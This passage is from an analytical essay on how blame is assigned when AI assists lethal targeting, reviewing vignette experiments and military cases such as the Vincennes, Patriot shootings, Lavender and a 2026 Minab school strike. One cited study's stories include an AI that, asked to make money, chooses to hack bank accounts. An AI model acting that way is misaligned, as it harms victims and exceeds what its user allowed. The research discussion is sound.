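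But scapegoating does not require a gap. In the three-minute case, the officials who carelessly set the limit deserve blame, so there is no gap. If people blame the analyst instead, they are still scapegoating her. Filler, for example, argues that AI does not inherently create an accountability gap and that any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, but he also expects institutions to push blame downwards. Kneer and Christen likewise think that misdirected blame should concern people on every side of the debate about gaps. To share that concern, one need only accept that people can be wrong about who deserves blame and how much.

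A retribution gap can also arise without a responsibility gap, because Danaher sets a higher standard for punishment than most philosophers set for blame. If the official who chose the three-minute limit was careless but not grossly negligent, he deserves blame, but not the punishment the family may want for a death. Someone would still have a reason to present the analyst to them as a more satisfying culprit.

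Whether there is a gap affects what an inquiry can achieve. In the three-minute case, a better inquiry could direct blame to the officials who deserve it. In the hidden fault case, nobody deserves it, so people can avoid scapegoating only by accepting that no one should be punished. Filler wants responsibility to follow authority, as when a naval captain loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. That seems fair if she had trained her crew badly, but if she had taken every reasonable precaution, punishing her would only move the scapegoating up the hierarchy. As a warning, Danaher cites the Japanese Second World War general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them.

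## Experiments on who gets blamed

Experiments can help show how readily people blame operators in general, which the accidents that Elish describes cannot. Researchers can change one detail of a story, such as whether a pilot is a person or an AI system, and compare the blame that people assign. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written stories that participants judge from the outside. Others put participants in the supervisor's position and ask how responsible they feel.

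### A war crime with a human or an AI pilot

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers into a vignette. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs the soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. After excluding people who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, Kneer and Christen had 307 participants: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

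Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, with the largest difference in Germany and the smallest in the United States. But they still assigned the AI some blame, although Sparrow had expected people to resist blaming a machine. The AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly above or below it in Japan.

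They also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI, a moderate difference of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in all three countries. American and German participants rated the general's responsibility clearly above the midpoint only when the pilot was an AI, while Japanese participants did so in both versions. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions, so participants seem to have shifted much of the responsibility from the AI pilot to the general.

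Participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot. It is therefore misleading for Kneer and Christen to write in their discussion that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. But participants did hold the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. An air force that replaced its pilots with AI might therefore find its generals blamed more than before, but no one blamed as much as a pilot would have been.

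Whether the participants were scapegoating the general depends on what he did wrong. He deserves a high responsibility rating if he knew that EMEX2 might kill prisoners, but he may not if he had good reason to trust it. Kneer and Christen accept that philosophers on each side of the debate about responsibility gaps will read the result differently. They also take it as support for Danaher's claim that people want to punish someone, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment, and judgments about the two can differ. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people in charge escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated a task to a machine rather than to a person.

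The general differs from the analyst in one important way. He sent the aircraft, but nobody asked him to approve the bombing.

### Sharing a mistake with a machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied people who work more closely with an AI. In four online studies with 1,801 participants in total, participants considered a story about a bank employee who processed loan applications with a partner, either another person or an AI system. An internal audit then found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the human employee). Some imagined that they were the employee, and others judged the employee as outsiders.

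In every comparison, the employee's score was higher when the employee worked with an AI than with a colleague. The difference was 7 points in the first study (47.8 against 40.8) and roughly 9 to 14 points in the others. The difference did not depend on how bad the mistake was. Participants shifted about as much responsibility to the employee when the team had put wrong numbers on files as when it had falsified clients' finances.

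A person could be assigned more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human and still receive less than half of it. In the first study, participants with an AI partner gave themselves 48 points, leaving slightly more than half for the AI. Those with a human partner gave themselves 41 and the colleague 59. Responses also varied more when the partner was an AI, with some participants taking nearly all the responsibility and others hardly any.

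Nyilasy and colleagues think the difference arises because people see an AI as less autonomous than a person. In their second study, participants rated how much autonomy each team member had, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the employee's score. The order of the questions weakens this evidence, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. Neither a threat to participants' sense of worth nor a belief that the AI had no mind seemed to explain why they took responsibility.

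The slider creates a larger problem because it offers no bank manager or software vendor to blame. Someone who believes that a machine cannot be responsible for anything has to move the slider towards the employee. A ten-point rise may therefore reflect only the belief that the AI could not be responsible, rather than a harsher view of the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plans in advance. Researchers who skip this step have more freedom to choose an analysis that gives the result they want, although it is reassuring that the same pattern appeared four times.

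Earlier research on shared driving had similar results. Awad and colleagues (2020) reported that when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes, as in the 2018 Uber crash, people blamed the automated one less. In their review of this research, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with work by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested.

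### Who chose the harmful act

Such differences may depend partly on which party made the harmful choice. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in five online studies with British and American participants. In each story, someone's bank account is hacked for money. The versions differ in whether the human or the AI had the idea and which of them carried it out. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily or neither.

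| What happened in the story | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked the AI to make money, and it chose to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided both to get money and to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack accounts, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

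Participants blamed the AI more than the human only when the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. When one party gave a full instruction and the other followed it, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI following instructions has little freedom to refuse, while a person can always say no.

The fourth row of the table is the closest to a supervisor's work, because it involves a person acting on an AI's proposal. The result suggests that people do not accept "the AI told me to" as much of an excuse. But everyone knows that hacking bank accounts is a crime, whereas the analyst did not know that the man on her screen was a civilian, so we cannot use the score of 87 to predict how much people would blame her.

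The amount of background in the story also affected how much participants blamed the user. In one study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants then blamed the user significantly less, even though the new version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another study described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen to hack, this lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

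If people react to real cases this way, a report that mentions only "the system" and the analyst could lead them to blame her more than they would if it also described the vendor and the ministry. The evidence is not very strong, because Carro and Lagnado compared groups they had recruited for different studies. The later groups were about eight years older on average, so some of the difference may have come from the participants rather than the story.

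### Where the machine's share goes

People may put some of the blame on an AI, but a court cannot make it pay. Nguyen and colleagues investigated how people reassign the AI's share of the blame when the law does not allow the AI to be held at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, criminals fake a kidnapping with a cloned voice, and in another, an AI deletes a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

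Of the 190 jurors whose answers in both cases passed the study's checks, 36 per cent assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them first gave identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, assigning the AI 15 per cent of the fault, and then dealt with that share in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
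| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the shares of the company, the victim and the user in the same proportions as before. Juror C reduced the company's share and gave more to the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user.

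The rate of leakage depends on what the jurors should have done. If the company ought to take over the AI's entire share, as Juror A assumed, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers, or 73 per cent. If Juror B's solution is the fair one, blame leaked in only 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. The higher figure assumes that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which a reasonable juror might reject. The lower figure is better evidence of scapegoating, because these jurors gave the victim or the user a larger share, relative to the company, than they had thought right a few minutes earlier. The user gained blame in 16 of those 26 answers.

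Even this figure may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds on a second reading. The users in these stories were also ordinary people giving instructions to an AI, not staff whose job was to check it. Still, the study gives a reason to watch what happens to the analyst if an inquiry first finds the software at fault and then has to name a person or organisation.

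### How responsible the supervisor feels

Participants in these studies judged stories, whereas the 274 participants in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. An alarm handed control to the participant, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six to choose from and others with four, two or only one. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

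Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less about the situation. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in every group. The abstract reports that their ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

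These feelings roughly match the control and knowledge conditions for blame, but they depended on how much choice participants seemed to have, even when that choice was not real. In the last round, no action could save the drone, yet participants with six actions felt more responsible than those with one. They could not have known that every action would fail. They had also made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, so they may have felt responsible partly for crashes that they could have avoided. Either way, an investigator should not treat a supervisor's feelings of guilt as proof of fault, because she may feel guilty about a harm that she could not have prevented.

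People felt about as responsible when choosing between two actions as when choosing between six. Faas and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make no practical difference. Participants could always reject every action, but rejecting them all would not have rescued the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The analyst's button for rejecting a flag is more useful because it can stop a strike. But if she has nothing to base a rejection on, the button may make her feel responsible without helping her much to prevent a mistake.

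The group with one action made the best decisions, because the AI left them the correct action in every round but the last. Limiting the supervisor's options made the drone safer but also made the supervisor feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues see this as a dilemma for anyone who requires human oversight for the sake of both safety and responsibility. They acknowledge that their participants were not trained overseers and that no real drone could crash.

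Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied how responsible people feel when they give orders that harm someone. In two laboratory studies, with 40 and 48 people, participants worked in pairs. One was the victim, who could receive real, mildly painful electric shocks, and the other gave the orders and earned five cents for each shock. The person giving orders was sometimes a commander, who decided freely and gave the order to either a human or a simple robot, and sometimes an intermediary, who passed on the experimenter's orders to a human. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. The table shows these ratings as a percentage of full responsibility.

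| Participant's role | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commander of a human | 81% | 76% |
| Intermediary | 56% | 56% |

Intermediaries felt much less responsible than commanders, although they could refuse to pass on an order to give a shock, and ten people in each study sometimes refused. Commanders felt at least as responsible when a robot carried out their orders as when a person did, and more responsible in the second study. This counts against the idea that commanders always feel relieved of responsibility when a machine does the killing. But the robot only pressed the button the commander had chosen, and a commander might feel differently about a weapon that picks its own targets.

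In the second study, Caspar and colleagues also measured indirectly whether people felt they had caused an outcome. People tend to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Participants estimated the time between giving an order and hearing a tone, and the researchers found no difference between commanders and intermediaries. Only 28 participants gave usable estimates, so the study could have missed a small difference. But the result raises the possibility that intermediaries report less responsibility because of what they think their role involves, rather than because they feel less like the cause of the shock.

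The analyst resembles an intermediary because she passes on a judgement that began elsewhere. She also resembles a commander because she has a decision to make, since the software recommends the man as a target but does not order her to approve him.

### Why the supervisor and the public may disagree

Faas and colleagues varied how many options a person had when working with the same AI, and found that people without a choice felt less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether a person's partner was an AI or a human colleague, and found that people put more responsibility on the person who worked with an AI. Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. A supervisor with one option could feel less responsible than a supervisor with six, and still feel more responsible than if she had shared the work with another person.

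Another possible explanation is that people go easier on themselves than on others. The fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues supports this only in part. Participants who imagined being the employee beside an AI gave themselves 56 points, while those who judged somebody else gave that person 64. But replacing a human partner with an AI raised the score by about the same amount in both groups, 10 points in the first and 9 in the second, so leniency towards oneself cannot explain that rise.

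What people knew about the supervisor's freedom probably matters more. The participants who oversaw the drone could see that five of the six actions were unavailable. The participants who read about the bank read nothing about limits on the employee, and seem to have assumed she could question or overrule the AI. Both results make sense if people assign responsibility according to how free they think somebody was. Outsiders who hear only that a human was working with an AI will tend to think she had a real choice, even when she knows she had only one available action.

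In the three-minute case, the analyst and a newspaper reader who does not know about the time limit could therefore agree about when a person deserves blame and still disagree about whether she deserves it. If so, publishing the limit should reduce the blame she receives. The experiments described here do not test this prediction, but researchers could do so by describing the same approval to two groups of outsiders and mentioning the three minutes to only one. Some people told about the limit might still blame her because her approval was the last step before the strike.

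### From experiments to inquiries and courts martial

Vignettes give every reader the same undisputed facts, whereas an inquiry has to establish the facts from logs, documents and witnesses, some of whom may want to protect themselves. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an inquiry would discover the three-minute limit, or whether its members would believe an analyst who said she had no time to look further.

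Participants in these studies also answered alone, within minutes, and with nothing at stake for anyone. Members of an inquiry or a court hear arguments from several sides and discuss the case together. Discussion might correct a hasty judgement or strengthen one that most members already share. The mock jurors came closest to real proceedings, because the researchers taught them simplified legal tests for fault. But the jurors were dividing fault for a compensation claim, and they did not deliberate.

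A court martial has a narrower task than these participants had. It must decide whether the accused committed a particular offence, which often requires proof of what he or she knew or intended. A participant who rated the analyst's moral responsibility at six out of seven might still acquit her. Similarly, a score of 60 on the slider in the bank studies does not correspond to any verdict, because criminal courts do not give verdicts on a scale.

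The participants were also civilians, and people with military experience may judge differently. They are used to the idea that commanders answer for their units, so they might be stricter with the general in the war crime story. They may also know what it is like to decide under pressure, which might make them more lenient towards the analyst. The difference Kahn and colleagues found between West Point cadets and civilians concerned deference rather than blame, but it is a reason not to assume that soldiers and civilians will respond to AI the same way.

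The experiments are probably most informative about the first public reaction to a harm, when people know little more than they would from reading a vignette. But the ministry and the vendor control much of the information after a real strike, and unlike researchers choosing the facts for a vignette, they have an interest in protecting some of the parties involved.

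## Military cases and who answered for them

The facts about a real strike emerge slowly, and the people who hold them may have something to lose by disclosing them. This section compares four well-known cases by what the system did, what its users could see, how long they had to decide, whom investigators or journalists blamed, and whether anyone was penalized. The two older cases predate the AI now used in targeting, but investigators published far more about them than the Israeli army or the Pentagon has about the two recent ones.

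### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, with the authorization of its captain, Will Rogers, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

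The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and screens that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the crew's accounts with the data that Aegis had recorded. The data showed that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and had transmitted a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread its data.

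These findings count against French and Lindsay's description of the disaster as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues are closer to the evidence in thinking that the crew rejected correct output, but they overstate how definite that output was. Aegis's data pointed to an airliner, and a crew member labeled the aircraft an "F-14".

"Worked as designed" is also a low standard. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not whether it was climbing, so the crew had to read its altitude from a smaller display and compare readings over time. The sailor checking identification codes had probably left his cursor over Bandar Abbas, so the code he read could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Kristen Dotterway, in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, suggested that the crew may have been given another aircraft's data. When American ships shared their data, the system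 gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number later passed to an aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that second aircraft. Nobody has proved that this happened, but an inquiry could miss such a cause if it checked only whether each component met its specification.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, not much longer than the analyst had in the three-minute case. His ship was still in a gun battle. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but other reports seemed to confirm an attack. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate USS Sides was nearby, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the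 aircraft to be no threat. His account suggests that a correct judgment was possible, although his crew was not under the same pressure.

The Navy identified the crew's mistakes but excused them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. The only proposed penalty was a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci overruled it. In 1990, Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

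The public version of Fogarty's report left out that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired, which *Newsweek* and ABC News reported in 1992 and Crowe confirmed. If Rogers had no good reason to pursue the gunboats there, he helped create the time pressure that later excused him, like the man at the gym who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet and then pleaded ignorance. An inquiry that began with the radar screen was unlikely to examine his earlier decision to pursue the gunboats.

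### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can engage aircraft and ballistic missiles with little human help. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

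According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary (2004), the Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for this classification were very broad and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot unit lacked the codes for one of the two ways of recognising a friendly aircraft. The unit's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. They saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them, got no friendly signal, and by most accounts had about a minute to respond.

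The crew accepted a wrong classification, but calling this automation bias would be unfair unless they had better evidence and ignored it. The British inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and that their training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

The second shooting raised a different problem, because the person who took the last step before the launch seems to have regarded it as preparation. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired once a launcher was ready.

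In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It criticised identification equipment that performed poorly, weak links between air defence units, and a way of operating that relied heavily on automation and taught crews to trust it. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, up to 40 of them American and the rest from four other countries. With so many chances for a unit to misclassify an aircraft, even a very low error rate would eventually lead to a death. No individual crew could see that risk, but the people who decided how to use the system could have estimated it.

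John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's response after a general asked why Patriot crews seemed to lack vigilance. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced the problem to the Army's earlier choices. It had automated tasks without working out what the people left in charge would need to know, and its routine drills had not taught crews to recognise when the software was wrong. Testers had seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft long before 2003. Hawley argued that better equipment would not be enough, because supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating it by hand.

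The general asked about the crews, but Hawley's answer shifted attention to the Army and came close to directly rejecting the moral crumple zone. But there is no public record of a penalty for the officials who had accepted the system's weaknesses, or for the crews. If those officials knew of the misclassifications and sent units to war without properly warning them, they meet the knowledge condition better than the soldiers did.

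### Lavender and the war in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and another, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a suspect came home.

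The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists early in the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and judged the system about 90 per cent accurate. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that he was a man, because the armed groups did not recruit women. One said he added only a stamp of approval. The sources also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

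If these figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If "90 per cent accurate" meant that one mark in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Checking their sex would have removed hardly any of them. These figures are not estimates of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and killed many people who were not on any list.

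The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target individually to check that it meets the rules of international law and the army's own. Part of this disagreement is about words, since a program that combines intelligence sources into a score could be a database to the army and an AI target list to Abraham. The dispute about the review is more serious, because twenty seconds and a check of the target's sex would not be an individual examination in any useful sense. Six officers described similar practices, which is better evidence than one officer's account, but they were anonymous, and the army has not published the logs that would show how long reviewers took.

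If the sources are right, there is no responsibility gap here, because senior officers knew roughly how often the system was wrong and chose a review that would leave most of its mistakes in place. In the analyst's case, by contrast, the vendor might have hidden the error rate. Simpson and Müller would ask whether the failure rate was justified and whether everyone took the necessary precautions. On the reported facts, not everyone did. The reviewers may deserve some blame too, since they knew how little they were checking, but they had much less power over the policy than the people who set it.

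No public record shows that the Israeli army punished anyone for approving a target from Lavender or for setting the rules of review. The army did discipline officers in a case with no reported link to Lavender. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen, an international aid group, and within days the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. The dead included citizens of allied countries, whose governments demanded an explanation. In 2025, Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, reported that it had studied 52 Israeli investigations into alleged abuses between October 2023 and June 2025 and found only one that had ended in a prison sentence.

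One senior figure connected with AI targeting, Yossi Sariel, resigned in 2024. He led Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, and had written a 2021 book calling for machines to help generate targets. He took responsibility for the unit's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, not for what its targeting systems did afterwards.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once been part of the base.

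There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an activist outlet's summary of a UN fact-finding mission's report, reports that weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. The first missile hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

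The death toll has settled at slightly under 160. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gave an early figure of at least 168. The Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Shalev reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

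The information about the target was also years out of date. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which dated the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still classified the building as an IRGC facility.

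### What Maven did

The argument about AI in this strike mostly concerns the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff plan an operation in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend munitions. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to search and summarise documents. Before the campaign against Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. It therefore helped Centcom strike targets as fast as it did on the first day.

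In the days after the strike, many commentators suspected that an AI system had chosen the school. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, disagreed. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over many years, and that human analysts had failed to notice the new walls or add public information about the school to the database. Other people would have reviewed the target a day or two before the strike, but if they had only the old information, they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, but that is far from certain. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, published by International Business Times UK, reports that several AI models marked the school as a military target when the evaluation company Vals later showed them satellite images. The tests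 do not show that any of those models played a part in the strike.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry had told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It was not clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to look for information that would disqualify a target.

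The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others may have failed to catch it because they thought the software was checking, which psychologists would call an error of omission. If Maven had no function that could have warned them, Palantir could be right that the software did what the contract required, and the officials could be right that reliance on it contributed to the deaths. Whoever let staff believe the software was checking, whether at Palantir, Centcom, or both, would then bear much of the blame.

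In July, Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the claim. If it is true, the commanders overrode a warning, which is a much more serious fault than trusting a program that gave no warning.

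AI's exact role remains unknown. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it ended up among those recommended for the first day. No public evidence shows whether the software ranked it highly or people selected it, whether any AI model examined an image of the school, or how long any reviewer spent reviewing the site. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry.

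### Who has answered for Minab

Several people in this case could have prevented the strike without knowing anything about AI. The same officials told the Los Angeles Times that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one and did not review the school. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. A review might not have caught the error, although mapping nearby civilian buildings was part of the job. The officials also blamed the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets.

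The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the investigators thought the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. They also wrote that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with an account that mentions only an old database entry, though both could be true. The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal trial's, and its finding concerns a state. To convict an officer, a court would have to establish what that officer knew.

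American leaders have given shifting explanations. According to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026), President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have been responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks". By June he was saying that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July, he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

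In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead an investigation and promised to share the truth when the Pentagon had it, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. The inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the congressional elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

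As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike or announced any disciplinary action. The most specific public accusation is against Hegseth, the person at the top of the Pentagon. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, has introduced a resolution to impeach him which, according to DeCamp, connects the strike with Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection and his removal of senior military lawyers.

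### Where blame stopped

| Case | Time to decide | Where blame settled | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The crew's errors, which the Navy excused, and Iran | None |
| Patriot, 2003 | By most accounts about a minute for the Tornado | Software, training and procedures | None |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Reportedly about 20 seconds | The system and the army's policies, in press reports that the army disputes | None |
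| Minab, 2026 | Unknown | Still disputed among analysts, users of Maven, commanders and Hegseth | None announced |

On this evidence, no supervisor in the four cases became a scapegoat in the full sense of taking severe blame for what others had done. The crew members on the Vincennes came closest. Fogarty's inquiry described their mistakes in detail, while the public did not learn where the ship had been until four years later. But they did make those mistakes, and the Navy did not punish them. "Human analysts" could still become scapegoats for Minab. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 would be easy to blame for recording them in the wrong system, although he or she seems to have been one of the few who looked at the site properly.

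Elish's cases of Three Mile Island and Air France 447 would lead us to expect a different pattern. An armed force may excuse everyone partly because punishing a supervisor would mean admitting that the strike was wrong, and it might then have to explain the orders and rules behind the strike. Secrecy also protects junior staff from public blame, since neither the public nor the victims' relatives know who approved a target. The World Central Kitchen case suggests that armies do discipline officers when allied governments press them to, so the protection depends partly on who the victims are. Four famous cases cannot show how often any of this happens, and they leave out strikes that no journalist or foreign government investigated.

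The lack of punishment does not establish a responsibility gap in each case. The shooting down of the Tornado comes closest to one, at least for the crew that fired, who had broken safeguards and no time. Even there, officials had known about the misclassifications. In Gaza and Minab, identifiable offices reportedly decided to accept a known error rate, shorten reviews or remove the staff who did them. If those reports are accurate, somebody does deserve blame, but no official has been willing to tell the families who.

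## Policing, border control and cyber operations

People who are wrongly arrested usually survive, can find out which officer requested the warrant, and can sue. Detectives also tend to have weeks to check a system's output, and a judge often has to approve the arrest. A detective who relies on a bad match therefore has fewer excuses than an analyst with three minutes per flag. But the detective is also easier to blame, because the court file names them.

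### Robert Williams in Detroit

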